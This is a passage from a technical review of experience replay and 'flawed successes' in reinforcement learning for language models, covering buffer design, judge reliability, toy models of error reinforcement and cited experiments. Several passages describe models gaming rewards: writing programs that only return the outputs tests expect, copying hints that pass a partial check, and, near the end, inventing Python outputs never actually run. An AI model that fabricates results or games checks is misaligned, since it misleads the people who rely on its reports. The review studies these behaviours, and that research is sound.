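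The LUFFY result is less dramatic. Zhan and colleagues write that on-policy training collapsed here too, but the mathematics score fell by only 1.4 points and the score on the other tests rose by 2.9. Replay scored highest in mathematics and slightly below on-policy training on the other tests. They attribute that shortfall to fewer fresh rollouts.

### Balancing age against the cost of fresh rollouts

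Arnal and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, ask how much staleness is worth accepting to save computation. In their basic design, some processors generate rollouts and add them to a buffer, which discards the oldest first. Others train on rollouts drawn uniformly at random from the buffer, leaving them there for possible reuse. A larger buffer contains older rollouts, while a smaller one makes training repeat the same rollouts more often. Generating more rollouts eases both problems but takes more computation.

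*RL Experience Replay* (2026), a technical summary of the paper, models the compute needed for each update. Let training on a batch take 1 unit of compute and generating that batch take μ units. Without replay, each update takes 1 + μ units. With replay, the training processors need not wait for new rollouts, so if W processors generate and T processors train, each update takes 1 + W/T units. With six processors generating and two training, each update takes 4 units. Moving one processor from generation to training reduces this by a third, to 1 + 5/3, or about 2.67 units. If the original split exactly balanced generation and training, each rollout would now be used in 1.8 updates on average.

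Cheaper updates help only if the model still learns enough from each one. In the model of Arnal and colleagues, the variance of an update depends on

σ²(N/R) × (1/B + 1/N + ρ/R)

B is the number of rollouts in an update, N is the size of the buffer and R is the number of new rollouts per update. A rollout stays in the buffer for N/R updates, and the variance of its contribution, σ², grows with that time. ρ measures how strongly stored rollouts are correlated because earlier ones shaped the model that generated later ones. Enlarging the buffer reduces 1/N but increases σ², so beyond some size it does more harm than good.

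The same model gives the best amount of reuse, B/R, as √(μ/(ρ + R/N)). If generation takes four times as much compute and N/R stays the same, the best amount of reuse doubles. Strong correlation lowers it. An earlier analysis, *On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (2021), likewise found that replay improves efficiency only when it adds to the effective number of informative samples. Near-duplicates and samples with very uneven weights add little.

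In experiments on competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, Arnal and colleagues reached the same accuracy with replay using up to about 40 per cent less computation. The model learned slightly less per update, but each update took enough less computation to make up for it. Larger buffers made learning slower and steadier, and sometimes led to higher peak accuracy. Arnal and colleagues suggest that mixing in older samples makes the training data more varied over time, which helps to prevent collapse.

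*RL Experience Replay* also tests two changes to this basic design. Positive-bias sampling reserves part of the replayed data for correct rollouts, because stale data does the most harm when the model trains on failures. AsymRE, short for Asymmetric REINFORCE, removes the importance ratios from the training rule and treats positive and negative rewards differently. The paper reports that AsymRE learned more stably than GRPO when data reuse was high. Early results for both changes were promising, but positive-bias sampling again favors successes, and importance weights do not correct for that selection.

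Tian and colleagues state that replay can reduce the variance of the update and offer a theoretical guarantee. The effect depends largely on whether old rollouts supplement the fresh ones or replace them, which may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that stale rollouts increase variance. For example, 64 fresh rollouts with weights of 1 have an effective sample size of 64. Adding 64 old rollouts whose weights average 1 but whose effective sample size is only 32 raises the total to about 85. If 32 old rollouts of the same quality instead replace half of the fresh ones, the effective sample size falls from 64 to about 43.

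ReFlow reuses old rollouts to reduce the number of fresh ones, so it has to control how stale they are. Tian and colleagues report that in systems that generate and train at the same time, a small delay between generating a rollout and training on it leaves processors waiting for the longest rollouts to finish, while a large delay harms learning. In their measurements, processors could be idle for up to 60 per cent of a training step. ReFlow fills each batch with a mix of fresh, slightly stale and replayed rollouts and adjusts the proportions at every step.

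### Limiting age and drift

A small buffer that discards its oldest rollouts limits staleness automatically. Prioritised replay may not, because a rollout that was given a high priority long ago can keep being sampled. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, multiply each rollout's priority by e^(−age/τ), where age is the number of updates since the model generated it. With their usual setting of τ = 500, this factor halves about every 347 updates.

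Ma and colleagues base this rule on effective sample size. For n rollouts, it is at most n × e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. A divergence of 1 leaves at most 37 per cent of the original sample size, and a divergence of 3 at most 5 per cent. They then assume that the divergence grows in proportion to the number of updates, which gives the rule its exponential form. They call this assumption a heuristic because the actual rate of change depends on the learning rate, batch size and task.

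Before the age factor is applied, a rollout's priority is the absolute value of its reward, plus a small constant. When rewards are either 0 or 1, this strongly favours successful rollouts. The table shows the best score each method reached during training. Scores for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, range from −1 to +3, and the other rows give percentages.

| Task | On-policy | Prioritised replay | Prioritised replay with age factor |
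|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering with search | 50.8 | 33.6 | 74.2 |
| AIME mathematics | 20.5 | 16.8 | 24.2 |
| Sokoban, simple | 0.49 | −0.91 | 2.30 |
| Sokoban, hard | −0.84 | −0.85 | −0.51 |
| FrozenLake navigation, text | 29.7 | 28.1 | 30.5 |
| FrozenLake navigation, images | 27.0 | 25.0 | 63.0 |
| Geometry with diagrams | 47.5 | 44.7 | 48.1 |

The replay runs included two extra updates for every update on fresh data, so part of their advantage over on-policy training may come from the additional training. Comparing the two replay columns with each other is fairer, because both include the extra updates. Without the age factor, replay did worse than on-policy training on every task in the table. Replaying old, highly rewarded rollouts can therefore hurt performance even when their rewards are accurate.

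The best decay rate depends on the task. On simple Sokoban, the best score fell from 2.30 with τ = 500 to 1.50 with τ = 1,000, and the run with τ = 1,500 failed as badly as the one with no age factor. On the text version of FrozenLake, τ = 1,000 was best at 33.6 per cent, while τ = 500 reached only 26.6 per cent, less than on-policy training in the main results. Weights correcting for how often each rollout was drawn raised the τ = 500 result only to 28.1 per cent, but that run held its peak to the end while the others declined.

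Replay with the age factor also stayed at its peak performance on tasks such as simple Sokoban, where on-policy training improved early and then got worse. It did not help on easy tasks. On school mathematics problems that the model already solved more than 93 per cent of the time, all three methods levelled off at about 97 per cent.

*Headroom-Drift Replay* directly measures how far the model has moved on each stored group of rollouts, instead of using age as a proxy. It takes the change in each token's log probability since the group was written, squares it, and averages the squares over the group. Training can replay the group only if this average, called drift, is below a threshold. If every token has become 1 per cent more likely, the drift is only about 0.0001, but the weight of a 1,000-token rollout is about 21,000. The threshold therefore limits the typical change per token, whereas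 VCPO tracks the product of the changes.

The method uses a second measure, headroom, to determine which groups to process first. In rollouts with a positive advantage, a token's headroom is 1 minus its probability, and in rollouts with a negative advantage, it is the probability itself. Average headroom is high when the model still assigns low probability to the successful text or high probability to the unsuccessful text, so there is more left to change.

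On five mathematics tests, *Headroom-Drift Replay* reports these results, averaged across the tests:

| Method | Average accuracy over 32 attempts | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| On-policy, with 1.5 times as many fresh rollouts | 33.4% | 55.6% |
| Replay of the most recent groups | 31.2% | 41.7% |
| ExGRPO (Zhan and colleagues) | 31.4% | 59.0% |
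| Headroom and drift | 35.3% | 55.7% |

The simple replay method performed worst, even though it drew every stored group from the previous step. Replay with headroom and drift used groups up to seven steps old, and 44 per cent of them were at least three steps old. The drift gate also rejected some of the youngest groups. Recency is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for useful replay. ExGRPO had a lower average than on-policy training, unlike in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, but it was the most likely to solve a problem at least once.

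Simple replay did much better when the model had to search for information to answer questions. It averaged 35.5 per cent, against 35.8 per cent for replay with headroom and drift and 32.0 per cent for on-policy training. Using 1.5 times as many fresh rollouts raised the on-policy average only to 32.1 per cent, and each step took 197 seconds, compared with 166 seconds for replay with headroom and drift. On a 7-billion-parameter model, headroom and drift had a clearer lead over simple replay, 39.6 to 37.4 per cent, though each method was run only once.

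The threshold for drift needs tuning. In the search task, three thresholds, each ten times the last, admitted 6, 40 and 94 per cent of the groups considered. Only the middle one filtered selectively while keeping training stable. Most stored groups never returned to training, while a small number returned repeatedly and accounted for most of the replay.

Neither headroom nor drift depends on whether a solution's reasoning is valid. A successful solution with flawed reasoning can pass the drift gate if the model is still about as likely to write it as before. But as training makes the solution's tokens more likely, they contribute less headroom, so its group tends to lose priority.

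## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

How much bad reasoning matters for replay depends on how many right answers come from it, and counting them requires an exact definition.

### What counts as a flawed success

A flawed success is a rollout with a right final answer and at least one invalid step. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this a "flawed positive" in *FAPO*. A rollout with a wrong final answer is an ordinary failure, even if most of its steps are good. An unusual solution is not flawed if every step is valid. For example, halving the top and bottom of 16/64 four times is a slow but valid way to reach 1/4.

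A wrong answer key is a separate problem, because the fault is in the check rather than the rollout. Such faults are easy to find in programming tasks, where a set of tests replaces the key. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) audited 2,821 cases in which a program earned a reward but failed stricter tests. Only about 48 per cent of the programs were wrong. In the other cases the fault lay elsewhere, for instance in a defective strict test. With a flawed success, the check works as intended, since 1/4 is the right answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that whether to call the reward a mistake depends on what the designer wants it to measure. The reward is accurate if it is meant to measure the answer, but wrong if it is meant to measure the reasoning.

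A model may also recall 1/4 from its training data and then write out a correct derivation. Every step in that rollout is valid, so it is not a flawed success, even though the model didn't use the derivation to find the answer.

In a multiple-choice physics question from *ContextRL* (2026), a model picks the right option after describing two magnets as attracting each other, when the picture shows two south poles, which repel. This is clearly a flawed success. A bare guess is harder to classify. If the model had written only the letter B, there would be no invalid step, and the answer would fall outside the definition. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a bare guess would also count as flawed.

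A solution is still flawed if its errors cancel out. For example, a model asked to compute 7 × 8 + 6 might write 7 × 8 = 54 and then 54 + 6 = 62, reaching the right answer through two wrong steps.

A solution that skips a proof step may or may not be a flawed success. Suppose the task is to show that n² + n is even for every integer n. One rollout factors this as n(n + 1) and stops without stating that one of two consecutive integers must be even. Any reader can supply that step, so nothing in the rollout is invalid. Another rollout checks n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that the claim holds for every n. The claim is true, but three cases do not prove it, so this rollout is a flawed success.

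Long rollouts often contain a mistake that the model later corrects. Taken literally, the definition of flawed success covers these rollouts too. Ding and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance on self-correction could be one form of it, but a judge that ignores corrected mistakes will find fewer flawed successes.

### The forms these flaws take

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four people examine right answers from a 4-billion-parameter model that had trained on final answers alone. They sorted the faults into six kinds:

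| Kind of fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0; x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Strikes out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2, 3 and concludes "for all n" | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | Writes the correct value after confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
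| Error that does not affect the answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

These faults differ greatly in how much harm they could do if training reinforced them. Striking out digits could do far more harm than omitting a check for division by zero, because a method without that check still usually works, while striking out digits usually doesn't.

Ding and colleagues give an example from the AIME 2024 competition. Alice chooses a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest member is in A. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of the members of A. Each member a accounts for 2^(a−1) of Bob's sets, and 2,024 = 8 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 + 1,024, so A is {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11} and the sum is 55. The model got the formula wrong and tried only sets of the form {1, 2, …, n}. It found that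 none fitted but still settled on {1, 2, …, 10}, whose members also add up to 55.

Coincidence is a less likely explanation for miracle steps. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer 83 per cent of the time for problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63 per cent for problems on which its solutions had other faults. This fits the idea that the model had memorised some answers and jumped to them when its derivation failed, though Mang and colleagues note that the link is only a correlation.

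### How common they are

Ding and colleagues tested three models of different sizes and families on mathematics problems from the DAPO training set, with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as judge. Between 20 and 40 per cent of the rollouts with correct answers had flawed reasoning.

The flawed share was highest on problems the model rarely solved. Simple arithmetic would produce this pattern. Suppose sound reasoning always succeeds and unsound reasoning succeeds 5 per cent of the time. If the model reasons soundly in 80 per cent of its rollouts on a problem, about 1 per cent of its successes are flawed, but that share rises to almost half if it reasons soundly in only 5 per cent. GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly, and these are also the solutions most likely to be flawed.

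Ding and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without replay and tracked the share of correct answers that were reached by flawed reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily, but this share stayed near 30 per cent. They attribute this to the reward, which is the same for sound and flawed successes. Another possible reason is that a better model starts to solve problems it used to fail, and its first successes on them are often flawed. The curve alone cannot separate the two explanations. When accuracy rises and the share stays constant, the number of flawed successes also grows. At a 30 per cent share, if accuracy rises from 40 to 60 per cent, flawed successes rise from 12 to 18 in every 100 rollouts, while sound ones rise from 28 to 42.

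The type of question matters too. Ding and colleagues checked a 32-billion-parameter model, trained in the ordinary way, with both the judge and human readers, who examined 20 right answers per test:

| Test | Flawed according to the judge | Flawed according to people |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 4 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 45.7% | 10 of 20 |

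The human samples are too small for precise rates, but both methods show that right answers come from wrong reasoning much more often on multiple-choice questions. A random guess on GPQA, which offers four options, has a one in four chance of being right, while an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which is hard to guess.

More attempts also produce more lucky answers. When Mang and colleagues had their answer-trained model try each AIME 2024 problem 1,024 times, it found the right answer at least once on 57.9 per cent of the problems, but produced a solution that their judge accepted on only 26.7 per cent. RLEP builds its pool through the same kind of repeated sampling.

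Larger models make these mistakes too. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which every right answer from their small model came from flawed reasoning, then gave them to leading models of 2025. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini did so in 12 of its 25. Because the team chose questions likely to produce such answers, these rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

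### How far to trust the judge

Nearly all these figures come from language models acting as judges, and many judges are too strict. Ding and colleagues call this the "over-critic" phenomenon: the judge catches most flawed solutions but also flags sound ones for trivial faults, such as leaving a fraction unsimplified. They tested judges on right answers with known labels:

| Judge | Flags that were justified | Flawed solutions caught |
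|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.1% | 90.8% |

Qwen3-32B, the judge used for the estimate of 20 to 40 per cent, is the most reliable of the three, but about one in seven of its flags is a false alarm. Ding and colleagues later trained a small detector that did slightly better and used it to penalise correct answers reached by flawed reasoning.

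False alarms distort trends as well as totals. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of flawed solutions and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones. If the true flawed share falls from 30 to 10 per cent, the share it flags falls from 34 to 18 per cent. A drop of two thirds looks like a drop of about half, so the flat line near 30 per cent could hide a modest improvement, though probably not a large one.

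Wen and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by judging every solution three times and reporting results for one, two or three approvals. If a judge wrongly approves 20 per cent of flawed solutions and its errors are independent, only 0.8 per cent of flawed solutions will get all three approvals. In practice, a model that misses an error once is likely to miss it again, so the benefit is smaller.

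### Rewriting the last tenth of a solution

In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) measured the role of luck in right answers without using a judge. They collected rollouts from two 30-billion-parameter models on the DAPO problems, kept the first 90 per cent of the reasoning in each, and generated new endings. If the reasoning already supports the right answer, nearly every new ending should reach it.

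On hard problems, new endings to short, correct rollouts reached the right answer only 74 per cent of the time. At all three levels of difficulty, the shorter the original rollout, the more its result differed from the average result of its new endings. This was also true of incorrect rollouts, many of which had been on the way to the right answer before a bad ending.

The 74 per cent figure does not mean that 26 per cent of the correct rollouts were flawed, because different mixes of solutions can produce about the same average. Suppose half of all unfinished solutions lead to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and the other half only 30 per cent. Then 60 per cent of rollouts succeed, and a quarter of those successes come from the weak half. New endings to the successful rollouts would succeed 75 per cent of the time, close to the measured figure. The average would also be about the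 same if every unfinished solution had a 74 per cent chance of success.

The test also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is valid. A sound solution can fail because the model slips in the last line, while a flawed one can pass every time if the wrong step comes early and the answer is already written. If the model has already struck out the sixes and written 1/4, every new ending will probably repeat that answer. The test therefore detects lucky endings but misses faulty methods that reliably give the right answer on a particular problem.

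Qian and colleagues next used the average result of eight new endings as the reward, instead of 1 or 0. This roughly doubled the compute needed to generate rollouts. One of the two models, Nemotron-3-Nano, reached 95.4 per cent on AIME 2026, against 91.5 per cent with GRPO and 91.9 per cent with GRPO using eight times as many rollouts per problem. The other, a Qwen3 model, rose only from 89.0 per cent with GRPO to 90.0 per cent. The new reward both lowers the value of lucky successes and raises that of unlucky failures, so the gain cannot be credited to either change alone. Qian and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its scores on AIME tests, including AIME 2026.

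### Reasoning that does not produce the answer

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether the written reasoning affects the answer at all. They used two measures:

- Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) cuts the reasoning off at each token and makes the model answer at once. If the final answer is already as likely after a few words as after the full text, CIR is close to 0.
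- Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) removes the answer from the text and has a second model work it out from the reasoning, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they differ.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle, with rewards based only on its answers. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer directly did about 5 percentage points better on average than one trained to reason first. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason first did 18 points better. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

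On the hardest level of the MATH problem set, by contrast, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 per cent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that training improves the reasoning when a task cannot be solved without it.

However, higher scores on these measures do not make the steps valid, as the paper's example from MATH shows. The task is to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. After training, the model reached this answer through detailed but wrong reasoning. It described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region, and calculated ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5.

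### Does training on answers improve the reasoning?

Wen and colleagues argue that it does. Their proof assumes that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the success rate of sound reasoning, β the success rate of unsound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages approach

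sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training should make sound reasoning more common. Suppose 40 of 100 rollouts are sound, with success rates of 90 per cent for sound reasoning and 25 per cent for unsound:

| Reasoning | Answer | Rollouts | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 36 | +0.98 |
| Sound | Wrong | 4 | −1.02 |
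| Unsound | Right | 15 | +0.98 |
| Unsound | Wrong | 45 | −1.02 |

The average advantage is +0.78 for sound reasoning and −0.52 for unsound reasoning, as the theorem predicts. But the average for unsound reasoning is negative only because 45 of those solutions failed. The 15 that succeeded each receive the same positive advantage as a sound success. Training can therefore strengthen unsound methods that happen to work while discouraging those that fail.

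This limits how far the theorem applies to replay. A buffer that stores only successes would keep the 36 sound rollouts and the 15 flawed ones but drop the 45 failures that the argument depends on. The update would still include some failures, but only from fresh rollouts.

The assumption can also fail on individual problems. Striking out the sixes in 16/64 always gives the right answer, 1/4, so on that problem the invalid method succeeds as often as a valid one. The error shows only on other problems, such as 36/64, where the same method gives 3/4 instead of 9/16. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that such exceptions exist and that training on them could reinforce incorrect reasoning.

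Their experiments suggest that training gradually improves reasoning. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, counting an attempt as a success only if the answer was right and a judge accepted the reasoning. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model stayed ahead even when each model had up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The gap was smaller on two easier tests, and the trained model did no better on a test with many physics questions. In their own training run, the share of right answers with valid reasoning rose from the start, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions were still flawed.

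Wen and colleagues found a slow decline in flawed successes, while Ding and colleagues found almost no decline. They used different models and judges, which may explain the difference. Neither result suggests that training on answers alone removes flawed successes quickly.

Some of the apparent improvement may come from the prompt. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B, which can work with its thinking stage on or off. They then measured how many of its right answers on 50 hard problems had valid reasoning:

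| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.6% | 63.6% |
| Trained with thinking off | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Trained with thinking on | – | 61.2% |

Training seems to improve the reasoning greatly when thinking is off, but turning thinking on in the untrained model gives most of the same improvement. When thinking is on both before and after training, training makes little difference. The experiment does not refute the result of Wen and colleagues, because it covers one small model and few problems, and they used a base model without a thinking switch. It does show that a change in how a model responds can be mistaken for a change in how well it reasons.

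Another experiment by Lin and colleagues gives clearer evidence of a real gain. They took 193 partly written solutions, changed one digit in the last step of each, and had the model continue. The untrained model still reached the right answer 8.8 per cent of the time. After 100 steps of training on answers alone, the models from three separate runs did so 43 to 53 per cent of the time, usually without starting over. A strict judge would still call every one of these recoveries a flawed success, because the wrong digit remains in the text.

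## The snowball effect: the argument and its evidence

A buffer that checks only final answers will store many flawed successes. Zhan and colleagues argue that the damage then grows, because repeatedly sampling these rollouts "contaminates training" and leads to systematic reasoning errors. The argument has five steps:

1. The buffer contains flawed successes.
2. Training on a flawed success makes similar reasoning more likely.
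3. Replay repeats this training more often than fresh sampling would.
4. The model writes more flawed successes, which enter the buffer in turn.
5. The errors last.

Zhan and colleagues do not explicitly say that new flaws re-enter the buffer, but this follows from their algorithm, which stores every new right answer unless all the rollouts for that question were right. They do not measure how the share of flawed solutions in the buffer changes.

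Several other problems resemble the snowball effect. In reward hacking, a model earns reward without doing the task, for example by writing a program that only returns the outputs the tests expect. The result is wrong, whereas a flawed success reaches the right result through bad reasoning. Entropy collapse is a loss of variety in the model's solutions, which can happen even if every solution is sound. Errors can also accumulate within a single answer, when an early mistake spoils the later steps, but this leaves the model's weights unchanged, while the snowball effect requires repeated training.

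### A toy model of one problem

The following illustrative model has one problem and three kinds of rollout: sound successes with probability s, flawed successes with probability f, and wrong answers. The success rate is R = s + f. A share k of the rollouts in each update comes from a buffer of successes, a share b of which are flawed. There are no importance weights, and each advantage is the reward minus R, so every success has an advantage of 1 − R.

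The logarithm of f/s rises when flawed successes gain on sound ones. Its rate of change is

(1 − R) × [(1 − 2k)(f − s) + k(2b − 1)]

To derive this, give each kind of rollout a score, and let the scores determine the probabilities in the way a language model's scores determine its next token. Training on a rollout with advantage A adds A to the score of its own kind, then subtracts A times each kind's probability from that kind's score. The change in log(f/s) is the change in the flawed score minus the change in the sound score. It has three parts:

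- Fresh successes add (1 − k)(1 − R)(f − s). The kind that the model writes more often gets more of the upward pushes.
- Stored successes add k(1 − R)(2b − 1), because a share b of them pushes the flawed score up and a share 1 − b pushes the sound score up.
- The subtraction that follows each stored success adds −k(1 − R)(f − s), because it lowers the more common kind's score more. For fresh rollouts, these subtractions cancel, since their advantages average zero.

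Suppose s = 0.2, f = 0.1 and b = 0.6, perhaps because an earlier, weaker model filled the buffer. At k = 1/4, the three parts are −0.0525, +0.035 and +0.0175, which sum to zero. The table compares this fixed buffer with one that always has the same mix as the current model's successes, a third of which are flawed:

| Replay share k | Buffer fixed at 60% flawed | Buffer matching the current model |
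|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0700 | −0.0700 |
| 1/16 | −0.0525 | −0.0758 |
| 1/4 | 0 | −0.0933 |
| 1/2 | +0.0700 | −0.1167 |

The learning rate affects the size of these numbers but not their signs. Without replay, sound reasoning gains because it is already more common. Replaying from the fixed buffer slows that gain, and reverses it when replayed rollouts make up more than 1/4 of the batch. In ExGRPO, half of the questions in a batch come from the buffer, and each of these has one stored rollout and seven fresh ones, so the replay share is 1/16. At that share, sound reasoning still gains in this example.

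ExGRPO also calculates advantages over the fresh and stored rollouts together. This lowers the advantage of every success, and in the example it moves the tipping point from 1/4 to 1/3.

### What changes when the buffer refills

A real buffer keeps receiving new successes. Suppose it holds 60 flawed and 40 sound solutions, and the model adds 60 successes, a third of them flawed. The buffer then has 80 of each, and even a replay share of 1/2 no longer favours flawed reasoning. Old flawed solutions therefore do lasting harm only if they change the model before better solutions dilute them.

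When the buffer always matches the current model, b equals f/R and the rate becomes

(1 − R)(f − s) × (1 − 2k + k/R)

The last factor is always positive, so replay changes only how fast the more common kind of reasoning gains, not which kind gains. Replay speeds up this gain when the success rate is below one half and slows it when the rate is above one half.

A snowball is therefore most plausible on hard problems. Suppose the model reaches the right answer by sound reasoning 2 per cent of the time and by flawed reasoning 5 per cent of the time. Even without replay, flawed reasoning gains at a rate of about 0.028. With a matching buffer, a replay share of only 1/16 raises that rate to about 0.049, an increase of 77 per cent. The new correct answers reached by flawed reasoning keep the buffer mostly flawed, as the snowball argument requires.

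Exact importance weights correct for an outdated mix of flawed and sound solutions in the buffer. Suppose the old model wrote flawed successes with probability 0.15 and sound ones with probability 0.10, so 60 per cent of the buffer is flawed. If the current model writes flawed successes with probability 0.1 and sound ones with probability 0.2, the weights are 2/3 for flawed solutions and 2 for sound ones. After weighting, the flawed share is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one third, the same as in the current model's successes. But each flawed success still earns the full reward, so flawed reasoning would still become more likely on the hard problem.

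The damped weights in ExGRPO do not make this correction. Replacing a token's weight w with w/(w + 0.1) gives an update proportional to 0.1w/(w + 0.1)², which is w times the derivative of the damped weight. This factor is about 0.11 when w is 2/3 and 0.05 when w is 2. Tokens that have become less likely are therefore updated more strongly than tokens that have become more likely, the reverse of what exact weights would do. This could bring back flawed reasoning that the model was becoming less likely to produce.

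The toy model leaves out transfer between problems, which could either weaken or strengthen a flawed method. Striking out the sixes gives the right answer for 16/64 but the wrong one for 36/64, and fresh failures on 36/64 would make the model less likely to use the method. A flawed method that works on many problems would instead be reinforced by all of them.

### Errors that grow without replay

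Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this kind of growth in training without a buffer. They study wrong answers that a faulty check accepts, which are reward hacks rather than flawed successes, but the mathematics is the same because in both cases the reward does not distinguish good rollouts from bad ones.

Their equation for the log-ratio of accepted errors to correct answers has two parts. The first, hack bias, grows as errors make up more of the accepted answers. The second, leakage, depends on whether updates that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. For the toy model's three kinds of rollout, the equation reduces to the formula above with k = 0, and errors gain only if they are more than half of the accepted answers.

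When problems share features, errors can become more common even if they start as a smaller share of accepted answers. In a choice task simulated by Moya and colleagues, 30 per cent of accepted answers were wrong at the start, and that share grew throughout training. The rate of correct answers rose at first and then fell. When wrong answers started at 10 per cent, the rate of correct answers kept rising during the run.

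They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those digits right and the earlier ones wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mix of 30 per cent correct answers, 30 per cent copied hints and 40 per cent rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4 per cent of its answers on test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

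The toy model would predict no drift from an equal mix of correct answers and accepted errors. Training probably favored copying the hint because the same simple habit works on every prompt, while a correct answer requires applying the rules to each new sequence. A flawed reasoning habit could spread similarly if it often led to right answers. The experiment also shows that errors can reinforce themselves without replay, so an increase in flawed solutions during a replay run would not by itself show that replay was the cause.

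Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone cannot guarantee that errors will be found, because the prompts, rollouts, rewards and model probabilities would look the same whether or not the accepted answers were correct. Information about correctness from outside the check can help. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers and using the results to adjust training brought the model to 95.2 per cent correct, and auditing all of them raised this to 97.2 per cent.

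### Code blocks in mathematics solutions

Zhan and colleagues' direct evidence for a snowball effect concerns a habit of writing code while solving mathematics problems. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each on questions of a different difficulty. The model solved easy questions at least 75 per cent of the time, but not always, and hard ones at most 25 per cent of the time. They used 17 rules to detect signs of Python code, and Qwen3-32B to judge whether the reasoning was valid.

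| Questions | Entropy without code | Entropy with code | Judged valid without code | Judged valid with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.09 | 0.15 | 73.4% | 61.9% |
| Medium | 0.07 | 0.14 | 64.7% | 54.5% |
| Hard | 0.10 | 0.16 | 56.1% | 47.4% |

At every difficulty level, solutions with code had higher trajectory entropy and the judge accepted a smaller share of them. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the model uses code as a shortcut when it struggles to write out a full argument. But the judge also rejected 44 per cent of the hard solutions without code and accepted almost half of those with it. Difficulty made a larger difference than code. Among solutions without code, the share judged valid fell by 17.3 points from easy to hard questions, while the gap between solutions with and without code was 8.7 to 11.5 points.

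The judge could see the code and was instructed to check whether the reasoning was complete as well as valid, so it may have marked some solutions down for using code instead of a written argument. The figures therefore don't show that code made the mathematics worse.

Zhan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about even and odd numbers. The integers p and q satisfy p − 1988q = n and 11p + 27q = m, where n is even and m is odd. Since 1988q is even, p must be even. Then 11p is even, so 27q must be odd, which means q is odd.

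One rollout with relatively high entropy combined the equations but wrote a coefficient as 2,215 instead of 21,895. Both numbers are odd, so the mistake did not change the answer. The model then wrote a Python program to check its work and made up an output without running the program. The program used the original equations, so a real run would have produced 21,895, but the made-up output contained 2,215. The model treated the made-up output as confirmation and went on to state that an odd number plus an even number is even.

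The judge correctly rejected this solution, but it accepted a lower-entropy solution to the same problem that also contained a false statement, that 27q is always odd. This is untrue when q is even, though the solution then gave a valid argument for why q must be odd here. Both solutions are flawed successes under a strict definition, but a valid or invalid label does not capture the large difference in how bad their reasoning is.

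In a geometry example, the task was to find the side AB of a triangle from two of its heights and some lengths. In a high-entropy rollout, the model put a point on the wrong side of the triangle and repeated itself without making progress. It then wrote a program to find AB from an equation that has no real solution, so running the program could not have given the right answer. The model invented an output of 25, which was the right answer but had not appeared earlier in the solution. In a third example, the model added a needless but correct program to a sound calculation, and the judge accepted it.

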